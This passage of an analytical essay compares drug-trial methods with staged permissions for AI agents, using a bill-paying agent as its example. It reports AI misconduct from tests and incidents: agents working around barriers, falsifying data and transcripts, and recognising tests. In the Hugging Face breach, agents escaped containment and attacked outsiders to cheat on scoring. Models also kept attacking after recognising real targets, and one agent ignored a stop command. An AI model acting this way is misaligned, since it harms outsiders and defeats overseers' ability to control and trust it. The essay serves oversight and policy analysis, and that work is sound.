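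Comparing two models in the same simulation should be more reliable than looking at either model's rate alone, because both face the same artificial conditions. But which model appears safer varies from test to test.

| Test | What went wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, very hard hacking problems | Attacked a planted target that was out of bounds | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, office tasks with a barrier | Worked around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
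| OpenAI, office tasks with rules on when to ask | Made an unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Apollo, simulated research | Falsified data | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI, simulated security exercises | Completed an attack on outsiders | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better in the first four tests and more than four times worse in the last. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the first test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have improved Astra's conduct in many situations but not in the one AISI chose. Someone who had seen only the first four results would have guessed wrong about the fifth. If one test's results can't predict another's, it is hard to have much confidence that they predict how an agent would behave at a building firm.

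The tasks in the transactions row are the closest to the payments agent's work. They were deliberately confusing, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But I would not want the owner to skip the later stages because of a 4.3% rate.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

One remedy is to make tests that an agent cannot tell from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents, kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's.

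Replayed tasks are much closer to real work than an invented crisis is, but the agents could still sometimes tell they were being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from a pair, Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time; it would have chosen a perfect imitation 50% of the time. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but this check could not account for tests the models recognized without mentioning them.

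The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misconduct, which could explain some of the fall from 73 to 34. It judged misconduct partly by reading the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. A drug trial would have the same flaw if its heart monitors worked less well on patients taking flecainide.

A replay would serve as evidence for wider permissions only if it were shown that models cannot distinguish it from real work more often than chance, and that its error rate matches the rate in the weeks after release. Both conditions are hard to meet. AISI reports that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, its original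 model still affected other models' verdicts.

Replay is also limited to records of work that agents did under their existing permissions, which matters especially when deciding whether to give them more autonomy. A firm whose agent has only ever drafted payments has no old conversations in which the agent moved money by itself.

### Examining the model's internals

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Li and colleagues summarise studies in which simple statistical methods detected awareness in these numbers, and others in which strengthening or weakening the signal changed the model's behaviour. The second group is evidence that awareness affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

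In principle, testers could suppress the internal signal of test awareness and see how the agent behaves when it mistakes the test for real work. They would have to show that the method catches awareness the model never puts into words, that it works on models other than those used to develop it, and that the error rate with the signal suppressed matches the rate in real use. The rates might differ because suppressing the signal could disturb something else. Like a drug with a modified molecule, a model with altered internals is a slightly different product from the one on sale.

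Access is another obstacle. Outsiders can examine a model if its developer publishes the weights, but developers of the most capable models mostly don't. Outside testers of those models can do only what the developer allows, and the developer has an interest in the result.

### Real permissions with low limits

The remaining remedy is to give the agent real permissions while keeping the possible loss small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a good reason for this. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its agents use the model more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. A day was too short to test the long, connected tasks that concerned the company most.

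Real use comes closest to a confirmatory trial, but it doesn't fully solve the surrogate problem. Good conduct with a $200 limit and a bookkeeper checking every payment is still a stand-in for good conduct with a $2,000 limit and a monthly statement. An agent may recognise close supervision just as it recognises a test. It also never faces some situations that matter, because a $200 limit gives it no chance to send $50,000 to the wrong place.

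A real trial would therefore have to show that the rate of serious errors stays the same as supervision falls. The agent should not be able to tell which payments somebody will check. The trial would have to repeat the comparison when the payment limit rises. This still cannot rule out a rare disaster that is possible only with larger permissions, but it measures the outcome the owner cares about, which neither of the other remedies does.

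### Checking test scores against later incidents

Medical researchers can also validate a surrogate by pooling many trials and checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* lists this and Prentice's criteria as the two classical methods. A similar study of agents would record each system's test score before release, then count its serious incidents per 10,000 tasks afterwards. It would be even more useful to compare successive versions of the same agent and see whether incidents fall when the score improves.

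There are currently too few comparable systems to tell. The Decoder reports that an AISI study gave five models the same kind of hacking tasks and found cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. With five systems, the correlation between test scores and incidents would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whereas 0.44 would be enough with twenty. The five models also came from two companies, so they are less independent than five unrelated drugs would be.

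The incidents are harder to count than the systems. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it records a product launch that had not yet caused any harm. AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions in July came from "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so counting them as 19 independent events would exaggerate the evidence. All four incidents that Anthropic has reviewed happened in exercises built by the same partner. Most reports also leave out how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from them.

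Safeguards would distort the comparison as well. A developer that sees a worrying test score will probably add monitoring or restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra. The model with the worst score might then have the fewest incidents, even if the test accurately predicted how it would have behaved without safeguards. More monitoring could also increase the number of recorded incidents by catching ones that would otherwise be missed.

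Payment agents would be easier to start with than general-purpose models, because the task is narrow and a wrong payment is fairly easy to define. If twenty companies sold them and each agent made 72,000 payments, an error rate of five in 10,000 would give about 36 serious errors per company, enough for a rough comparison with their test scores. The companies would have to define a serious error in the same way, and auditors would have to look for errors that no supplier had complained about.

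## Which assumptions of drug trials fail for AI agents?

Drug regulation depends on facts about drugs and drug companies that the FDA did not create by itself. Carpenter and Ezell set these out as conditions for approval regulation: a regulator has to know what the product is and who is responsible for it, measure its risks, see the tests, and prevent evasion of the rules. They conclude that these conditions may not yet exist for the most advanced AI models, though they don't think the obstacles are permanent.

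A payments agent meets some of these conditions better than a general-purpose model does. But two assumptions that can be taken for granted with most pills fail for agents: that each person reacts to the product independently, and that a failed test harms only people who agreed to take part.

### What the product is and who answers for it

A drug is a particular molecule, so every patient in a trial takes the same thing and statisticians can pool the results. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the argument, warns that the usual methods become less reliable as the differences between the things being pooled get more complicated.

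The payments agent is a model combined with instructions, tools and permissions, and somebody could change any of these between two invoices. Retraining the model also changes the product. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs new tests. Carpenter points out that a broad definition would spread inspectors over too many products, while a narrow one would let risky systems escape review.

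The law could settle much of this as it did for drugs, by tying each approval to one fixed combination of model version, instructions, tools and limits. That is practical for an agent that only pays bills. However, each improvement might need another trial.

Drug companies are easy to find because developing a drug is expensive, a company needs a patent to profit from it, and one sponsor takes responsibility for the application. The main AI developers are just as well known, but thousands of building firms could be running the agent, each with its own settings. Doctors and the courts restrain careless use of drugs, but no comparable profession oversees how a building firm uses its software. Supervising that many users closely would take a lot of people. For comparison, American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter.

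A rule making the developer the sponsor for all its customers would help, because the developer can collect records from every firm. The rule would work less well if cheaper methods let many small companies build or modify capable models, which Carpenter and Ezell consider possible.

### Measuring risks and seeing the tests

Doctors know that drugs often damage the liver, which blood tests reveal the damage, and roughly how often it leads to something worse. Carpenter says medicine took a century or more to reach this point. For advanced AI, nobody has a complete list of possible harms, let alone a probability for each. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst case has already happened. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

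A payment to the wrong supplier is much easier to define and count than most AI harms. The difficult harms are the ones nobody thought to list. Before 2026, few people would have listed "joins hundreds of other agents in attacking an outside company" as a possible side effect of a test. Incident reports should lengthen the list, as reports of side effects did for drugs, but for drugs this took decades.

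Drug trials are also hard to hide. The sponsor registers the drug with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians know about the trial. It is harder to see what happens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

An AI developer can run a test in its own datacentre without any outsider knowing. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say OpenAI chose the scope, which left out earlier incidents in training, and could remove non-public information from their report. They also say the company removed nothing important to their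 conclusions, except where they note it. This was more access than AI developers usually give, but it depended on OpenAI's permission, whereas the FDA can inspect a drug trial without the company's invitation.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A law that gave a regulator this access could let it see the tests, though an agent might still recognise them as tests.

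### Making the limits hold

Selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. Thieves are also unlikely to steal a rejected drug and treat patients with it. But an AI model is a file that a thief could copy, and a laboratory abroad could build a similar one under weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think datacentre owners might notice the enormous amount of computing needed to train an advanced model. Widening an agent's autonomy needs no such computing, however, because the owner of the building firm only has to change a setting.

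American proposals would do little about that setting, because they mostly concern dangerous models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block such models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill that would require permits for advanced AI work and give a new department access to developers' datacentres.

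Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. If payments agents at 5,000 firms each made two $2,000 payments a day and misdirected all of them for a month, the $600 million loss would still be below the bill's damage threshold.

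Banks may be better placed to enforce limits on a payments agent. They could refuse payments from unapproved agents, much as insurers refuse to pay for unapproved drugs, and could apply the $200 limit themselves. This would not help with agents that write software or answer patients' questions, because no single institution has to process everything they do.

### Copies that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each clean payment is independent evidence. Patients come fairly close to meeting this assumption, since one person's liver failure does not usually make the next person's more likely. Copies of one model are much more alike than patients are. If an unusual invoice layout causes the agent to make mistakes at one firm, it will probably do so at every firm that receives such invoices.

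Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping reduces the value of a sample:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. The tasks fail independently if r is 0, and all the tasks in a group succeed or fail together if r is 1.

Suppose a developer tests an agent on 10,000 tasks in ten groups of 1,000, perhaps one group for each brand of accounting software, and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or 50.95. Dividing 10,000 by 50.95 gives about 196, so the test provides about as much information as 196 independent tasks.

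The table shows what happens if the developer spreads the same 10,000 tasks over more groups. The last column applies the rule of three to the equivalent number of independent tasks.

| Groups | Tasks in each group | Equivalent independent tasks | Upper limit on the error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,681 | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,897 | 0.04% |
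| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Agents produce data far faster than patients. A developer could run a million simulated payments overnight, while a drug company may need years to enrol 3,000 people. This speed helps only if the tasks are varied. With ten groups and r at 0.05, a million tasks provide as much information as about 200 independent ones, barely more than 10,000 tasks did. Adding more tasks in the same ten groups would never raise the figure above 200. Speed also doesn't help detect harms that take time to appear, such as a supplier's complaint a month later.

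This is a problem for stage 5 of the payments protocol, which compares two sets of 200 firms, each firm making about 360 payments. If r were 0.05 within each firm, the 72,000 payments in each set would provide only as much information as about 3,800 independent payments, and the comparison needs about 63,000. r is probably much lower for such rare errors, but even at 0.001 the payments would be equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones, which is still too few. A developer can't estimate r well from a few errors, so it would be safer to recruit more firms than to collect more payments from the same ones.

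Shared failures can also make accidents rarer but larger, so a trial is more likely to miss them. Suppose each of 5,000 firms has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about five firms have one each day, and the developer soon notices. If one trigger causes them all, the first failure comes after about three years on average and hits all 5,000 firms on the same day. A six-month trial has an 83% chance of ending before it happens.

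### The Hugging Face incident

A bad reaction in a Phase I trial normally harms only the volunteer. The drug tested at Northwick Park, for example, could not have injured anybody outside the trial. But a test of an AI agent can injure strangers if the agent gets out of the test environment.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, and switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full ability. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it had relied on controls meant to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents were also supposed to be unable to communicate with each other.

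Both limits failed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test so they could cheat. The trouble was heavily concentrated in one group of tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

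Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) says they also used four accounts on four other services. The agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent this. In late May, staff saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded an internal system, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day.

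Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises meant that they did.

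In the most serious case, four runs of the model Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. These runs shared a model and a scenario, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' conduct matches what people want). That is a fair description of how the attacks began, since the models had good reason to think their targets were part of the exercise, but it is a poor excuse for the four runs in which a model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised this, which is encouraging but happened in only one run.

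A drug trial volunteer with a bad headache can tell the doctor, but an outsider harmed by an AI agent may not know that there has been a test, so the developer can't rely on the victim to report the harm. The earliest breaches date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed.

### Records and the off switch

Agents are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a developer can record every action. Wijk and colleagues could read the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents and work out why they had joined the attack. Doctors can't explain a drug's side effect that directly from a blood test. But the record was missing a small part of the activity, and agents had falsified short passages in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The researchers also had so much material that they left much of the analysis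 to AI systems, which were often unreliable.

The larger problem was that nobody checked the records in time. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, recording can make an agent trial safer than a drug trial in this respect, as long as someone checks the records during the trial.

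A developer can also stop a copy at once, whereas the doctors at Northwick Park could not stop the drug already in their patients' blood. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If agents at 5,000 firms made a total of 10,000 payments over an eight-hour day, about 625 would go out in that half hour, which might be tolerable with a $200 limit.

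But someone has to decide to use the switch. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the run in June but did not think it necessary. In July, eight days passed between the start of the breach and the alert that led to the shutdown. The switch also has to work. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* mentions an OpenAI agent that kept running after a stop command until someone intervened manually, though it gives few details. And stopping an agent does not recover data it has already copied.

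### People who never agreed

Before a drug trial begins, an ethics board reviews the plan. Volunteers hear about the known risks, agree to take part and may leave at any time. Hugging Face and the owners of the four accounts had no such choice.

The payments agent raises a milder version of the problem. The firm's owner agrees to the trial, but the suppliers and staff whom the firm pays do not. They don't get to approve the firm's human bookkeeper either, and she can also pay them late. If the agent makes the same kinds of mistake about as often as a bookkeeper would, and the firm corrects them, the lack of individual consent is not a strong objection. It is a much stronger one when a test could expose strangers to a kind of harm they would not otherwise face.

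American rules allow some emergency drug trials on patients who cannot consent, such as those who arrive at hospital unconscious, but researchers must first consult the community and publish their plans. An AI developer could do something similar by telling suppliers about a trial, giving them someone to contact and promising to cover their losses. An independent board could judge the risk to outsiders and refuse permission. These steps would not amount to consent, but they would give outsiders some protection before the test begins.

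### What vaccines show

Some medicines also put people who don't take them at risk. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child and, very rarely, paralyse someone else. Some gene therapies use viruses that patients may shed. Regulators still test these products in phases. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States had a form of approval for vaccines in 1902, when it had none for ordinary drugs.

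Phased testing is still possible when outsiders are at risk, but that risk has to be tested too. Researchers can measure how much virus the first patients shed, and for how long, before they treat more people. Carpenter and Ezell say that specialists in infectious disease often know at least some of the warning signs. An AI developer should likewise test whether its barriers hold before relying on them in other tests.

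The comparison with drug trials is weaker for a capable agent that can use a whole computer. A weakened virus can spread in only a few ways, and researchers know most of them in advance. When OpenAI's agents could not solve their tasks, they looked for new ways around the barriers, and after OpenAI closed one route, they found another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An agent that can only submit small payments to a bank, which checks each one against a fixed limit, is a much better candidate for phased testing because it has far fewer ways to harm strangers.

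## How could each widening be earned and kept reversible?

When the developer offers the building firm the next stage, the owner can make two mistakes. She may let an unfit agent pay bills by itself, or she may keep a fit one drafting for another year while her bookkeeper does work the agent could have done. The first mistake leads to a missing payment and an angry supplier, but nobody is likely to notice the second.

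Drug regulators face the same imbalance. Since the 1970s, critics of the FDA have complained of a "drug lag", in which patients suffer or die while a useful medicine waits for approval. If the agency approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can print the victims' names, but people who die waiting rarely know which drug would have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to ask for too much evidence.

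### Matching the evidence to the disease

Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, however serious the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that medicine took this figure from other industries, mainly manufacturing. Patients may die if a regulator wrongly rejects a good drug, whereas a factory that wrongly rejects a good batch loses some money.

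They instead estimate how much each mistake would damage patients' health, using American data on the burden of each disease, and look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected damage. The table shows how often a trial should be allowed to pass a useless drug under this method. The figures for the two cancers come from the revision that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat published under the same title in 2019, and the other two are from the 2015 paper.

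| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% |

A patient dying of pancreatic cancer has much more to lose from missing a good drug than from trying a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual 2.5% false-positive threshold is too lenient.

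The exact percentages depend on how one weighs side effects against lost years of life, and Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that patients and drug companies would weigh them differently. But the main idea doesn't depend on those weights. A regulator that uses one threshold for everything implicitly assumes that the relative harm of the two mistakes is the same for every disease.

### A reversible permission and an irreversible one

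The same reasoning gives a simple rule for agents. Let W be the loss from widening an unfit agent's permissions, D the loss from holding back a fit agent, and p the probability that this agent is unfit, given all the evidence so far. Widening has the lower expected loss when

p < D / (D + W)

Suppose that waiting six months costs the building firm $1,000 of the bookkeeper's time. The owner is considering two permissions.

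The first lets the agent make payments under $200 to known suppliers. An unfit agent would waste $100 a day, and the owner would notice after 30 days and switch the permission off. That makes W $3,000, so she should widen if the chance that the agent is unfit is below 25%.

The second lets the agent send any sum to any account immediately. An unfit agent could lose $99,000 that the bank cannot get back, so the limit on p falls to 1%.

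These limits can't be compared directly with the drug thresholds, which cap how often a useless product passes a test. Converting them requires knowing what share of the tested agents are unfit. If half are unfit, and fit agents pass 80% of the time, a pass justifies the first permission as long as no more than 27% of unfit agents pass, and the second as long as no more than 0.8% do. If nine in ten are unfit, those figures fall to 3% and 0.09%.

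Quicker checks can substitute for some of the evidence. If the owner would notice the waste within a week, W drops to $700, and it makes sense to try the first permission even if the agent is more likely than not to be unfit. But reversing a permission means recovering the money as well as switching the permission off. Allowing a payment that nobody can recover requires strong evidence, however quickly the owner would notice the waste.

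The owner must also include other people's losses in W, such as those of the staff if the agent loses their wages. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that a drug for 100,000 people needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000, because a wrong decision affects more patients. Likewise, a permission that 5,000 firms will use should get a larger trial than one that 50 will use.

### When a useless product is worth submitting

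The number of unfit agents, treated as fixed so far, depends on the test, because an easy test attracts worse products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to Isakov and colleagues' proposal to use looser thresholds.

Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless. If the chance of passing is q, approval is worth V and the test costs C, the company gains on average by submitting the drug whenever

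qV > C

The table applies this to a trial that costs $10 million. The first three rows are examples from Bates and colleagues, and the last uses a threshold close to the one for pancreatic cancer.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit if approved | Average result of submitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | Loses $5 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | Gains $40 million |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | Loses $5 million |
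| 25% | $1 billion | Gains $240 million |

In the second row, companies with useless drugs apply. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, then 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. In the third row, the stricter test deters those companies from applying, which keeps out even the useless drugs that would have passed by luck.

Bates and colleagues also apply the condition to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two independent trials, a useless one passes about once in 1,600 attempts, so submitting it pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one ordinary trial is enough and the cost stays the same, that threshold drops to $2 billion. The lower threshold is a reason to worry about the FDA's move in 2026 to ask for one main trial by default,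 though the agency still expects supporting evidence.

A company with a drug that will probably fail makes much the same calculation as one deciding whether to test a placebo, though few companies would knowingly test a placebo. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which extends the model to applicants who dislike risk, warns that real companies may have more complex motives, such as keeping a good reputation with the regulator.

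### Cheap tests and private rehearsals

Older models of drug approval assume that the regulator can see the company's experiments, an assumption that AI developers can easily break. In Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment. In Henry and Ottaviani's 2019 model, the regulator also sees when the company runs a test and knows what the test costs.

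An AI developer could privately try twenty versions of the payments agent on a copy of the test and submit the luckiest. The official result would then look much stronger than it is.

Even without rehearsals, tests of agents are cheap enough to make bluffing attractive. The agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-draft test. If each attempt costs $5,000 and the permission is worth $1 million to the developer, the developer gains $45,000 per attempt on average. A developer allowed to keep trying until the agent passes will spend about $100,000 on average to get a permission worth ten times as much.

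A regulator could respond by making the test stricter, or by taking a deposit that the developer loses if the agent fails. Here a deposit of about $47,400 would remove the average gain. But an honest developer's agent with an error rate of only 0.1% would still fail 26% of the time, so the developer would lose about $12,300 on average. That might deter a small company from applying, though a large one would hardly notice. Bates and colleagues find more generally that if applicants dislike risk, terms that keep useless products out may also discourage some good ones.

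### Letting the permission grow with the evidence

An ordinary approval gives the same reward to a drug that barely passes as to one that passes easily. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) identifies this as a weakness, because a dishonest applicant's possible profit then depends on market size rather than the strength of its evidence.

Bates and colleagues propose a *statistical contract*. The applicant pays for the trial and receives a licence that caps its earnings, with a higher cap for a stronger result. The regulator sets the terms so that a useless product earns, on average, no more than the cost of the trial.

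The contract measures evidence with an *e-value*, a score that averages at most 1 if the product is useless. The cap on profit is this score multiplied by the cost of the trial. If a $10 million trial produces an e-value of 20, the company may earn up to $200 million. A useless drug has at most a 5% chance of scoring 20 or more, so a company cannot expect to make money by testing one.

The contract can also run over several rounds, in which the applicant pays for more data and the evidence accumulates. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) covers trials that change as their results come in.

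This kind of limit suits agents better than drugs. The FDA does not limit what a company earns from an approved medicine, and introducing a limit would be a big political change. An agent's developer already controls how many payments the agent may make and how large they are. The staged protocol's cap on daily volume works similarly, rising as the agent makes more clean payments.

However, the contract limits the developer's profit, not the losses the owner cares about. An agent that earns its developer $5 a month could still empty the owner's account. A regulator would need a separate cap on possible harm, and the lower of the two caps should apply.

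### Before the permission widens

The right threshold doesn't help if the later study never produces an answer. American women were hard to recruit for Makena's trial once they could get the drug from their doctors. A developer can avoid this problem by enrolling all 400 firms in the randomised comparison and assigning them to groups before it sells the wider permission to anyone else.

Waiting for the study's result delays access for everyone outside it. Suppose a six-month wait costs 5,000 firms $1,000 each, or $5 million in total, if the agent turns out to be fit for the first permission, and saves them $15 million in total if it turns out to be unfit. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is unfit is above 25%. Below that, the developer could open sales as soon as the study is full, much as Novartis did with imatinib.

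The study also needs half its firms to stay at the old stage. In a drug trial, a patient who suspects she is on the placebo may drop out and try to get the drug elsewhere. A building firm might change a setting to give its AI more autonomy, so the developer should lock that setting for the length of the study. Compensating the 200 waiting firms with $1,000 each would cost $200,000.

It would be sensible to keep a few firms at the old stage after the study ends. Fraudsters learn new tricks and suppliers change their invoices, so an agent that was safer than the bookkeeper last year may not be safer now. The firms should volunteer and be free to leave. A group of 100 might take months to reveal even a doubling of serious errors, so random checks would still be needed.

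Before the study starts, the developer must also say what would count as success. After the main result for Makena failed, Covis searched for a group of women whom the drug seemed to help. An agent produces far more data to search, including errors per payment, money lost, hours saved and complaints for every kind of firm. If a developer may pick the best of 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Under the bluffing condition, those odds make almost any agent worth submitting.

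Nobody can list every possible harm in the study plan beforehand. If the agent pays every bill correctly but emails the firm's bank details to a supplier, the study should still count that harm, even if the plan mentioned only payments. The monitoring committee should therefore be able to stop the study for a harm that nobody predicted, but the developer should not be able to claim success on a measure it chose afterwards.

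### Letting permission lapse

Japan's rule for regenerative medicine ends a permission unless the company produces better evidence. Under a similar rule, each permission for the payments agent would cover one version of the agent and last, say, six months. If the developer did not renew it in time, the agent would go back to the previous stage and the bookkeeper would resume approving its payments.

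Makena stayed on sale because every month of argument brought the company another month of revenue. Automatic expiry deals with this problem by making delay cost the developer money. But extensions can weaken the rule, as they did in Japan, where officials extended HeartSheet's term and let it stay on sale while they considered its application. A developer should get at most one short extension, perhaps 30 days, and only if the regulator caused the delay.

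Frequent expiry would sometimes take permissions away from fit agents. If a fit agent is tested every six months and has a 10% chance of failing each time, it has a 19% chance of losing its permission at least once in a year and a 47% chance in three years. Renewal should therefore depend mainly on the agent's whole record at work, with a new test only if its version or its work has changed. Firms would also need notice before a permission lapses, because a bookkeeper who learns on Friday that she must approve every payment from Monday may not have the time.

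Expiry also helps because people who granted a permission can be slow to admit that they were wrong. The FDA, for example, excused a failed Zepzelca trial because of its dose, which the agency had itself accepted. An independent reviewer might have been less forgiving. In a small firm, the owner who chose the agent could ask her accountant to review its errors. For a product that thousands of firms use, a body that did not approve the widening should do the review.

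But a separate judge can be very slow, as Makena's 904-day hearing process showed. For agents, the suspension should come before the hearing. A monitoring committee could suspend the permission, and the separate body would then have a fixed time, such as 30 days, to confirm or lift the suspension. Some suspensions would be mistakes, but if the agent only goes back to drafting, each mistake takes up a month of the bookkeeper's time.

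### Taking back one permission

A developer can withdraw one of an agent's permissions and leave the others in place, just as the FDA withdrew only one of Zepzelca's two uses. If the agent keeps paying invented suppliers, the developer can stop it from adding new suppliers but let it keep paying the existing ones.

A withdrawal is easier to enforce for software than for a drug, because a developer can make the withdrawn action impossible at every firm on the same day. A doctor can often still prescribe a drug for a use that has lost approval, as long as the drug stays on the market.

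Withdrawing only some of an agent's permissions is risky if the fault is more general than it looks. An agent that pays a fake supplier may be bad at spotting fraud in general, and could later accept altered bank details for a real one. A developer will also have tested only a few combinations of permissions, so removing one permission should return the agent to a combination that has already passed a test, even if this means removing a second.

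None of this works if the firm can no longer manage without the agent. Midodrine and Makena stayed on sale partly because patients had no other approved drug. A building firm could put itself in the same position if, once the agent runs the account, the owner lets the bookkeeper go or the bookkeeper forgets which suppliers send misleading invoices. The owner would then have a reason to ignore bad news about the agent.

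The remedy is to keep someone in practice. If the bookkeeper makes the payments by hand one day in twenty, the firm gives up only 5% of the time the agent saves. Keeping a trained person on the payroll costs much more, and for some firms it could cancel most of the benefit. A developer might share the cost by providing on-call bookkeepers for many firms, but the service would need enough of them to cover every firm at once, because one fault could affect all the firms on the same day.

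### What binds developers now

Hardly any of these rules bind AI developers today. Anthropic once had a similar rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

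Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. The company now sets public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also keeps some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

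The argument about competitors has some force for agents too. If one developer keeps its payments agent at the drafting stage, customers may move to a rival whose agent pays bills after less testing. But this risk supports a rule that covers every developer, such as a limit applied by banks. Anthropic itself says third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers.

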